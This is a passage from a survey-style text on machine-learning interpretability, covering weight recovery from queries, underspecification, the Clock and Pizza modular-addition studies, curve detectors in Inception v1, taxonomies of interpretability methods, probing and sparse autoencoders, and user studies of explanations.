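The result is the complete network, up to the reordering and rescaling of units described earlier. The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks, apart from rare coincidences in the weights. It also assumes that the output's slopes change at every boundary, and that the boundaries of any two connected units cross somewhere. If one unit is on only when the other is off, a small change to the weight between them changes no output, so queries could not determine that weight exactly.

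In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Some of the networks were untrained, while others had learned to classify handwritten digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. The recovered weights were very accurate, although the algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights. The number of queries used to recover the first layer grew in proportion to its number of units.

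These were small networks, and *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) lists scale and complex architectures as limits of its method. The method requires units made of linear pieces, so it doesn't apply to smooth functions such as GELU. It also fails for networks with pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values in an image. A company can defeat it by adding a little noise to the outputs.

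Recovery also needs queries far outside the ordinary data. The algorithm searches far from the origin, where the boundaries are further apart and easier to distinguish. Suppose the two-unit network above accepted only non-negative inputs, for which it outputs the larger number. The network ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁) also outputs the larger of two non-negative numbers, but its weights are different, and no reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other. Only an input with a negative number can distinguish them, such as (−1, −2), for which the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

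Even a perfect recovery only gives the analyst a parameter file, which then has to be interpreted.

### What a test score leaves open

Most people who judge a model have only a fixed test set and an accuracy score, not the model's response to every input. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They show that such models can behave very differently on other data.

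D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days a person is infectious, D. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10, but about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. Two of the fits they compared predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

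They found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then ran stress tests, which measure performance on inputs chosen to reveal particular weaknesses:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
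|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Familiar objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

On pixelated images, the networks differed about 20 times as much as on the standard test. The standard score also poorly predicted which networks would do well on the altered images. A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, was more accurate throughout, but its copies still varied far more on images with changed contrast than on the standard test.

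Models with equal accuracy can still give different answers. Pairs of the 50 ResNets typically disagreed on 16% of the standard test images, despite almost identical scores, and on 51% of the ObjectNet images. Comparing the networks' answers image by image would therefore have revealed some of the differences without a stress test.

The problem also affects medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The copies differed more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test. They also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection. The models were about equally accurate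 for British people, but their accuracy varied much more for people from other backgrounds. They are a realistic version of the earlier models 3x₁ and 103x₁ − 100x₂, which agree only when x₁ = x₂.

Training several copies of a model and comparing them can reveal underspecification, because an underspecified procedure produces some copies with a given fault and some without it. The comparison works only on inputs where the copies differ, and someone has to think of those inputs first. Training more copies would not expose the fault in the pneumonia model. Asthma really did predict survival in the model's training records, so any accurate model trained on them would tend to learn the association.

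### Two ways to add on a clock

Even if a network answers every possible question correctly, its answers may not show how it calculates them. The network that adds by rotation, described earlier, places two numbers on a clock face and adds their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Clock algorithm and reports that some networks use another, called Pizza.

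The Pizza algorithm starts with the same two points on the clock face, but takes the midpoint between them. On a twelve-hour clock, every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. The midpoint of 9 and 5, for instance, lies halfway from the centre towards 7. Doubling the angle turns both 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock into 2 o'clock, the right answer. A network with ReLU units can do this approximately, because

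|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs instead, which the attention mechanism makes possible.

With w = 2πk/p as before, the scores for a possible answer c are

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 8 + 6, 9 + 5 and 10 + 4, the Clock algorithm gives the answer 2 a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza algorithm gives it 0.87, 0.5 and 0. The Pizza algorithm fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on a clock with 59 numbers, where no two are exactly opposite. The networks also combined several frequencies, so pairs that scored low at one frequency could score higher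 at another. Keeping only one frequency in a Pizza network reduced its accuracy to 33%, while keeping three gave 91%.

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention and one whose attention was fixed. Both answered all 3,481 possible questions correctly, so the networks could be distinguished by the scores behind their answers but not by the answers themselves. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers in the question, as the Pizza formula predicts. When the researchers isolated one frequency at a time, this formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. If the scores count as the output, the two networks learned different mappings that give the same answers.

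Some of the evidence about the inside of the Pizza network also came from input-output probing. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by listing the relevant layer's outputs for every possible input, without working out how its weights do it.

In the later paper *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the trained networks use different algorithms. They downloaded two of the original networks, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza, grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at each group's weighted sums before the ReLU. In both networks, these values formed the flat disc that results from adding the two points, as in the Pizza algorithm. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible but does not arise naturally in training.

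*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a more abstract procedure that both kinds of network share. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the right answer is the one that fits all the frequencies. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several different numbers.

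Zhong and colleagues' measured difference in scores still stands, but it may come from details within one algorithm, so the case is weaker evidence than it first seemed that training produces unrelated algorithms for the same task. Networks can still arrange the numbers differently. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained a design that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, its values formed a torus (the surface of a ring) rather than a disc.

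### Two functions with the same prototype

Prototypes leave even the answers open. Among inputs of length one, x₁·x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are both highest at (0.71, 0.71), but they differ elsewhere:

| Input | x₁·x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5, the highest | 1.41, the highest |
| (−0.71, −0.71) | 0.5, the highest | −1.41, the lowest |
| (0.71, −0.71) | −0.5, the lowest | 0 |

If these models calculated risk scores from two measurements, a doctor who saw only the shared prototype would conclude that a patient with high values of both is at high risk, which matches both models' predictions. But for a patient with low values of both, one model predicts the highest risk and the other the lowest.

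Searching for the lowest output as well would tell these two functions apart, as would a search from a different starting point that found the product's other peak. But Geirhos and colleagues proved that even a perfect search for the highest and lowest outputs guarantees little about a neural network's other outputs.

A model's responses to all possible inputs determine the prototypes of its outputs but not those of its internal units. For example, the earlier identities for multiplication give two networks that both compute x₁·x₂ exactly. One squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the other squares x₁ + x₂, x₁ and x₂. The unit that squares x₁ has the prototype (1, 0), which no unit in the first network has.

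Prototypes of internal units can still help with reading the parameters, because they suggest what each unit stands for. They only help if these labels are right, and one group of researchers took unusual care to check theirs.

### Curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one layer of Inception v1. The network was trained only to classify photographs, but these neurons seemed to detect curves, each at a particular angle. Some researchers doubted that neurons have such clear meanings, so the group tested in several ways whether these neurons detect curves.

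Computed prototypes always showed curves, even when the search rewarded variety among the images. This is evidence that the neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something that often appears with them. But a prototype shows only what a neuron responds to most strongly, and the neuron could also respond weakly to something unrelated.

To cover the rest of the range, Cammarata sorted more than 800 real photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly they activated one of the neurons. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, and weaker ones often came from curves that were too flat or at the wrong angle. Many of the top images showed clocks, so the neuron might have been detecting clocks. To check, the group multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights leading to the neuron, and found that the curved parts of the images were responsible.

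Most of the photographs that activated the neuron did so only weakly. In the most awkward result, clear and imperfect curves accounted for just 55% of the total activation when the group weighted each activation by its size and frequency. They attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves missed in the labelling. Closer inspection did reveal subtle curves in many of these images, but the neuron may still have a minor second function.

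Photographs don't come with a measured angle or radius, so the group also drew artificial curves and varied one property at a time. Some simple drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average. The neurons responded across a wide range of radii, and colour had little effect, but they responded only to a limited range of angles. They responded less to sharp corners than to rounded ones, so they were not detecting just any shape at the right angle. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

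None of these tests explained how the network detects curves. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the group read the algorithm from the weights. Early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into lines and small curves, and the curve neurons combine those. A curve neuron has positive weights from line detectors whose angles match the curve's angle at each point. The ten neurons use nearly the same arrangement at different angles, so understanding one explains much about the others.

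The group then tested this reading by building a replacement. They wrote a short program that set the weights of a new network according to the algorithm, without copying the trained weights or using training data. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the original ones did across a range of angles and radii. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of the weights, because a serious mistake in the algorithm would probably have spoiled the match. However, the artificial version handled colours and textures less well, so the algorithm explains how the neurons detect simple curves better than it explains their full behaviour on photographs. Since different weights can produce similar responses, the match alone does not prove that the original network works the same way, and the evidence for that comes from reading its weights.

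Cammarata and colleagues don't know why the neurons respond more strongly to a curve with short lines sticking out at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. They suggest several possible reasons, including the spokes of wheels, the detection of fur and a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors, but don't clearly favour one. They also don't know how to make the neurons less sensitive to tiny changes.

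They also argue that if every method gives the same picture of a neuron, "it's unlikely we're missing something big." However, they missed a structure that Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Structuring Sparsity*, by looking for groups of directions in the network's activations instead of studying neurons one by one. All the curve detectors read from this single continuous structure, in which nearby positions correspond to similar curves. The earlier tests correctly indicated that the neurons detect curves, but they all started from individual neurons and so could not show that the network represents curves as one continuous family.

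## How other classifications divide the same methods

Different classifications put the same interpretation method in different groups. Integrated gradients, for example, use slopes to divide one prediction among the input features, which makes them a form of input-output probing. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) classes them as "inspection", together with partial dependence. Geneticists group gradients with reading weights, and a major survey of network internals omits input attribution.

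None of the published schemes discussed below exactly matches the division into input-output probing, parameter inspection and prototype search. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, comes closest. It sorts methods by what they produce: summaries of features, model internals such as weights, data points (counterfactuals as well as prototypes), or a simpler model that imitates the original.

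### What the main classifications sort

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency (how does the model work?) from post hoc interpretability (what else can the model tell me?). Transparency has three forms:

- Simulatability: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning.
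- Algorithmic transparency: people understand how the training behaves, for instance that it always reaches a unique solution.

These are properties of a model, whereas parameter inspection is something a person does. Anyone with the file can inspect a large network's weights, even if the network has none of the three properties. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

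*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these three levels, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Lipton applied the last level, "algorithmic transparency", to training, but both this paper and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) apply it to the calculation that leads from input to output. Deep networks don't meet Lipton's definition because their training comes with few guarantees, though one could argue that any network with published weights meets the newer one.

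Lipton's post hoc group covers most input-output probing and prototype search. It also includes finding the training examples whose activations are most similar to a new case's, which requires access to the model's internals. Lipton calls the division "not absolute", since some post hoc methods try to find out which parameters matter. Roscher and colleagues use "post hoc" more narrowly, for information extracted from a model's inputs and outputs.

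Montavon and colleagues distinguish interpretations from explanations. A prototype is an interpretation because it turns an abstract concept, such as a class, into something a person can look at. An attribution is an explanation, which they define as the set of features that contributed to the decision about one input. Partial dependence fits neither definition well. They do not cover parameter inspection because they want to describe what a network does, not its inner workings.

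Guidotti and colleagues instead sort methods by which of four problems they solve. Model explanation means building a readable model that imitates the whole black box, and outcome explanation means giving reasons for a single prediction. Inspection means producing a picture or text that shows some aspect of the black box's behaviour. Transparent design means training a readable model from the start. This scheme helps someone who knows what they need, but it separates similar techniques. LIME counts as outcome explanation and integrated gradients as inspection, although both give every feature a score for one prediction.

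*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 300 works on neural networks and sorts them by the part of the network they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. Very few of the methods it covers only read the parameters. Under "weights", for example, it describes training a mask that hides as many weights as possible while the network keeps its performance on one subtask. The weights left uncovered are those the subtask needs, but finding them takes data and many runs of the network. One exception is a group of methods that divide neurons into modules by analysing only how the weights connect them.

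Neuroscientists often use the three levels of analysis proposed by David Marr, which He and colleagues illustrate with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it might represent them in decimal or binary and follows steps such as carrying digits. At the implementation level, it consists of gears or chips. The levels classify questions, and one technique can help answer questions at several levels. For example, querying a network on every modular addition problem establishes that it adds correctly, and the scores it used to choose its answers also gave researchers evidence about its algorithm.

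Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that Marr's levels are trivial for an uninterpreted trained network, because its representations are just lists of numbers and its algorithm is just the forward pass. They therefore distinguish semantic interpretation, which identifies what the representations stand for, from algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations on them. Searching for inputs that strongly activate a neuron is semantic interpretation. They compare attributions and counterfactuals to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only stimulus and response, but regard the two approaches as complementary.

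*Opening the Black Box* (Azodi, Tang and Shiu, 2020), a genetics paper, distinguishes probing, perturbing and surrogate strategies. Perturbing means changing the inputs, and a surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original. This scheme is the one most likely to confuse a newcomer, because probing here means looking inside the model, which is nearly the opposite of input-output probing. It includes methods that examine weights, gradients and activations, and some that search for prototypes. For example, Azodi and colleagues count it as probing to find the ten DNA sequences that most activate a unit. If all ten contain the motif ACGGTC, the unit may have learned to detect that motif.

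The table shows roughly where the three categories fall in each scheme:

| Scheme | Input-output probing | Parameter inspection | Prototype search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Post hoc | Mostly transparency | Post hoc |
| Montavon and colleagues | Explanation, for a single input | Outside the scope | Interpretation |
| Guidotti and colleagues | Model explanation, outcome explanation or inspection | Transparent design, for readable models | Transparent design, for selected examples |
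| Räuker and colleagues | Outside the scope | Weights and subnetworks | Mostly neurons |
| Marr's levels | Mostly computational | Algorithm and implementation | Representation |
| Azodi and colleagues | Perturbing, except gradients | Probing | Probing, for internal units |
| *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* | Feature summaries | Model internals | Data points |

### Methods on the boundaries

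Implementation invariance is a useful test for a borderline method. A method passes if it gives the same results for any two models that compute the same function, even if their parameters differ. Gradients pass this test, but guided backpropagation fails it.

Prototypes of a model's output also pass the test. Prototype search therefore differs from input-output probing in its aim, which is to find an input that represents something rather than to describe how the output responds. Counterfactuals fall between the two, because software searches for them as it does for prototypes, but a counterfactual shows where the decision changes near one applicant and doesn't represent a class of applicants.

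Surrogate models combine two categories. Trepan, a method from 1996 that Guidotti and colleagues describe, queries a neural network and fits a decision tree to its predictions. Because the network can label any number of invented cases, the tree doesn't run short of data at its lower splits. Collecting the predictions is input-output probing, and reading the finished tree is parameter inspection, but the parameters belong to the tree, not the network. A reader can learn about the network from the tree only to the extent of the tree's fidelity, the share of cases in which the two give the same prediction. If they agree on 90 of 100 patients, the fidelity is 90%, even if both are wrong about some of the 90.

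A method from 1999 uses all three approaches. It queries a network to find prototypes for each class, then trains a decision tree on the best ones as a surrogate for the network, and a person reads the tree. Azodi and colleagues' scheme puts surrogates in a separate category, which is convenient for a biologist choosing software but isn't needed to understand what a surrogate shows.

Nearest-neighbour models are harder to categorise. To classify a new case, such a model finds the most similar stored case and copies its label, so its parameters are the training examples. *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, notes that the model can store billions of points and still be interpretable in a sense, because a person can describe its procedure in one sentence and see which example decided a prediction.

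Many of these parameters are not prototypes. Suppose a model stores tumours of 1 and 2 centimetres as benign and tumours of 6 and 9 centimetres as malignant. It switches from one label to the other at 4 centimetres, halfway between 2 and 6. Deleting the tumours of 1 and 9 centimetres would change no prediction. The boundary depends only on the largest benign tumour and the smallest malignant one, and neither represents its class well.

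In the simplest image models, a picture of the weights can look like a prototype. The Gradient's essay describes a linear classifier for handwritten digits whose weights for the digit 0, drawn as an image, show a ring with a blank centre. The three categories give the same result for a linear function, so this picture fits all of them. This overlap ends in deeper networks. For example, in a convolutional network from the same essay, the picture of the slopes differs from one handwritten 3 to another. First-layer filters still resemble the patches that activate them most, because their weighted sums are linear.

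Prototype networks such as ProtoPNet store their prototypes as parameters. Rudin stresses that the model actually computes its output by comparing inputs with these prototypes, so the explanation isn't post hoc. PRISM, a language model design from Ley and colleagues, also stores prototypes, and the methods for studying them fall into different categories. Calculating a prototype's effect on the token scores is parameter inspection. Finding the training texts that activate it most is prototype search, since the texts stand for an internal unit. Switching it off and observing the change in the output is an intervention inside the network, which doesn't fit any of the three categories. Ley and colleagues had another language model write a short label for each prototype, mainly from the first two kinds of evidence.

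### Activations

Activations are the most important omission, because they depend on both the parameters and the input. Prototype search uses them to choose inputs for a unit, but researchers also study them in at least three other ways.

One way to study a network's internals is to train a probing classifier, which predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe probing classifiers as among the most widely used tools for this purpose, with uses that include finding which layer holds a given piece of information and detecting hidden behaviours.

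The choice of classifier affects the answer. Suppose two units have activations x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, and the question is whether they carry the product x₁·x₂. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right. A nonlinear one can get all four right, but it may be doing the multiplication itself. Davies and Khakzar give an extreme example, a language model trained to write captions from the activations of a fixed image network. One could call the language model a probing classifier, but much of the skill in writing captions comes from the language model itself.

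*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) warns that a linear classifier's success doesn't show that the network uses the information. For example, if a unit copies a patient's age but all its outgoing weights are zero, a classifier can read the age perfectly from that unit, although the unit has no effect on the prediction.

Probing classifiers need a property chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few features, don't. If a is the list of activations, d₁, d₂ and so on are the features' directions, and c₁, c₂ and so on are their strengths, which can't be negative, a common version minimises

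‖a − (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second favours descriptions with few active features. In the earlier example, two neurons hold three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the activations are (−1, 1.74), both neurons are active, but the autoencoder can describe these activations with the second feature alone, at a strength of 2. Someone still has to work out whether the network uses this feature and what the feature means, usually from the inputs that activate it.

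Causal interventions test whether a network uses an activation. The researcher changes the activation while the network is running and observes the effect on the output. In an example from Räuker and colleagues, switching off the only neuron that detects dogs should make the network worse at classifying them. The effect can depend on the input and on what else the researcher changes. The earlier network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) outputs 5 for both (5, 2) and (2, 5). Switching off its first unit reduces the output to 2 for (5, 2) but has no effect for (2, 5), because the unit was already at 0.

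Neural networks need a fourth category for methods that record or change activations, because so much research on language models now consists of this work. One could fit these methods into the three categories by treating the network as two parts that meet at some layer, the first mapping inputs to activations and the second mapping activations to outputs. An intervention at that layer would then be input-output probing of the second part. But the whole network's mapping from inputs to outputs doesn't determine what happens at that layer, so two networks with identical outputs can give different results. The work also requires access to the inside of the network, which input-output probing doesn't. A linear model or a small decision tree doesn't need the fourth category, because its only intermediate values are parts of a calculation that a person can already read.

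### The influence of training data

Another group of methods traces a prediction back to the training examples that shaped it. The direct way is to delete an example, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Retraining a large network for every example would take far too long, so researchers estimate the result. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes two approaches. One uses influence functions, which approximate an example's effect from the slopes and curvature of the loss. The other fits a linear function that predicts a network's output from the subset of the data used to train it.

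Take a model with a single parameter that predicts the average of its training outputs. If these are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, it always predicts 6. Without the 20, it would predict 2.5, a change of −3.5. For a squared loss, the influence function estimates the change as

(6 − 20)/5 = −2.8

which has the right sign but is too small, because deleting one example in five is a large change.

Five training outputs of 6 would also produce a model that always predicts 6, and deleting any one of them would not change the model. The two models have the same mapping and the same parameter, so neither querying them nor reading their parameters could reveal the difference. Influence concerns how a model was trained, so studying it is separate from interpreting the trained model, though each can inform the other. The Alignment Forum post *what is interpretability* suggests that if the most influential examples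 are unrelated to a decision, the model may have learned a spurious correlation.

### A model's own account of its reasons

One can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. Räuker and colleagues compare this to asking a person what they are thinking, which is usually much more effective than studying their brain. But they wrote in 2022 that it was very unclear how accurately such explanations describe a model's decisions.

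One reason to doubt a model's explanations of itself is the way it learns to give them. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which one model chooses the moves and another explains them in words. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so its training rewarded it for matching them, whether or not the first model chose its moves for the same reasons.

A model's explanation is an output of the model being studied or of a second model attached to it, so it is better to treat it as a hypothesis than as a separate category of method. If a model's explanation for rejecting a loan application is that the income was too low, an analyst can raise the income and resubmit the application. If the model still rejects it at every plausible income, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. If the model approves it, income affects the decision, but features the explanation didn't mention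 may also matter.

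## What domain experts learn from each category

An interpretation can be correct and still not help the person who reads it. A domain expert may want to predict a model's output, catch its errors, decide when to rely on it, or learn from it about a subject such as a disease. The categories suit these uses to different degrees:

| Use | What can serve it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Parameter inspection for a small model, otherwise queries | Large models have too many parameters to follow |
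| Catching an error | Real examples similar to the case, or queries that change it | The expert must be able to recognise a wrong answer |
| Deciding when to rely on the model | Queries on many cases with known answers | An explanation of one case doesn't give an error rate |
| Learning about the subject | Predictions averaged over real cases, or realistic prototypes | An association in the model may not be a cause |

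*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* recommends explaining single predictions to physicians and a model's general behaviour to scientists. Calderon and Reichart also used a language model to classify 2,000 papers on interpreting models of language. People outside that field rarely used explanations of internal components. They often chose SHAP and LIME, probably because the software is easy to use. Popularity doesn't show that a method helps, so researchers have run experiments with users.

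### Visible coefficients and unusual apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 lay people to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either all eight or only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and only some participants saw its coefficients. The smaller model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Both models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test, so only the presentation of the model differed.

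In the first experiment, people who saw the two coefficients predicted the model's output best, and people who saw all eight did worst, behind even those who saw none. But people who saw the two coefficients didn't follow the model more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. For ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

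The test also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its prediction far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who couldn't, even though the coefficients showed its cause. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

The third experiment asked people for their own estimates before introducing the model, and measured how far they then moved towards its prediction:

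weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the small model with visible coefficients and the large one without. This time, seeing the coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the errors.

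Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms, so in a fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. Seeing the coefficients again made people worse at correcting the error if they had not been warned, but made no significant difference if they had.

Coefficients can still help someone find errors. The researchers used them to design the unusual apartments, because the large coefficient for bathrooms showed where the model would go wrong. Reading the parameters may therefore be more useful for checking a model in advance than as extra information beside every prediction. The experiments tested only lay people on one kind of task, so they don't show how an estate agent would have done.

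### Heatmaps and similar examples

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice when an image classifier is wrong. The 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. Most also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two were attribution maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from a method that searches for the image regions that most support the label. The third was a heatmap that marked the main object without using the classifier. The fourth showed the three most similar training images with the predicted label, based on the classifier's activations.

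| Shown besides the label and confidence | Correct judgements, varied objects | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map of supporting regions | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images helped most with varied objects. For example, if a classifier labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the real lorikeets shown beside the photograph have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. The similar images were less useful for dogs, because the wrong label often belonged to a breed that looked almost the same as the correct one.

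The test was deliberately hard. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had ordinary labeling errors, and the rest were adversarial images, altered to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on the dog images.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for a realistic mix of unaltered images. For varied objects, an automatic rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold would be right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%. But the map that ignored the classifier helped about as much as the attribution maps, so part of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object. For dogs, only the group shown similar images beat the automatic rule, by 82.9% to 81.1%.

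A smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers and photographs of varied objects gave a similar result. The six who were shown similar images were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who were shown Grad-CAM. Both groups were very small, and the participants were experts on the methods rather than on the objects pictured.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps with networks that use prototypes. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. In one task, people saw a bird photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was right, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on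 the explanations. One of the four methods, BagNet, is a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches and displays it as a heatmap.

| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right species picked, when the model was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

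People accepted more than half of the model's wrong predictions with every method. When the model was wrong, they picked the right species only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet, so the heatmaps did little to help them correct its errors.

The figures for the prototype networks depend heavily on how researchers presented the networks to participants. ProtoTree can make up to ten decisions about a photograph, but participants in Kim and colleagues' study made only the last two, because pilot studies had shown that the full explanation was overwhelming. Davoodi and colleagues object that this study hid the strength of each match and sorted the prototypes by class, so people did not follow the network's procedure. When they showed people this information in their own study, participants guessed ProtoPNet's answer almost every time. However, they were testing whether people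 can predict the network's output, while Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell if the output is right.

Participants nevertheless valued the explanations. They would switch to a model without them only if it were more accurate, by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. If the explanations don't help people catch errors, this preference could lead them to choose a worse model.

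### Finding a fault without knowing what to look for

The people in these experiments knew that any given prediction might be wrong. Someone checking a whole model before use has a harder task, because the fault could be anywhere in it.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company examining a model that predicts who earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The researchers had built in six common problems. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as if someone had filled in missing values. Six participants used an additive model with its shape functions, and five used SHAP with a model made of many decision trees.

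Participants found an average of 2.5 problems. Only four noticed the false ages, although both tools showed a spike at 38. One participant who missed them wrote that the "explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Prospector exposed the same kind of fault in the diabetes data, so a chart can reveal it, but only if the viewer treats the spike as suspicious. Only one participant noticed that three names for the same employer appeared as separate categories.

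In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, those with the additive model read the charts more accurately than those with SHAP and found the task less demanding. This comparison favours parameter inspection over input-output probing, but the two groups also had different models and chart designs. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, helped develop this kind of additive model.

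The researchers rearranged the feature names for some participants so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to use it. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready. Many relied on general experience or on the existence of the charts.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a hospital tag in X-rays of children's hands. When they added the signal to an image from another class, a faulty model switched its prediction to the class linked to that signal more than 85% of the time. This simple input-output test reveals the fault immediately to anyone who thinks to try it.

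The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants had heard about possible irrelevant signals. Along with the predictions, participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, a concept-based explanation, or no explanation. The concept method, TCAV, finds a direction in the activations that represents a concept chosen by the user, and measures whether moving in that direction raises a class score.

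Without a warning, the median rating of the faulty model was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Their hesitation did not always mean they had found the fault, since people who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3. With a warning, the faulty model's median rating fell to 2 with TCAV but stayed at 3 with the other explanations.

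A map can highlight a tag only if the image contains one, and TCAV can test for a tag only if someone supplies it as a concept. Maps also gave false positives. For models that did not rely on the tag, the maps scored 0.41 to 0.81 in similarity to a map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and random ones almost 0.

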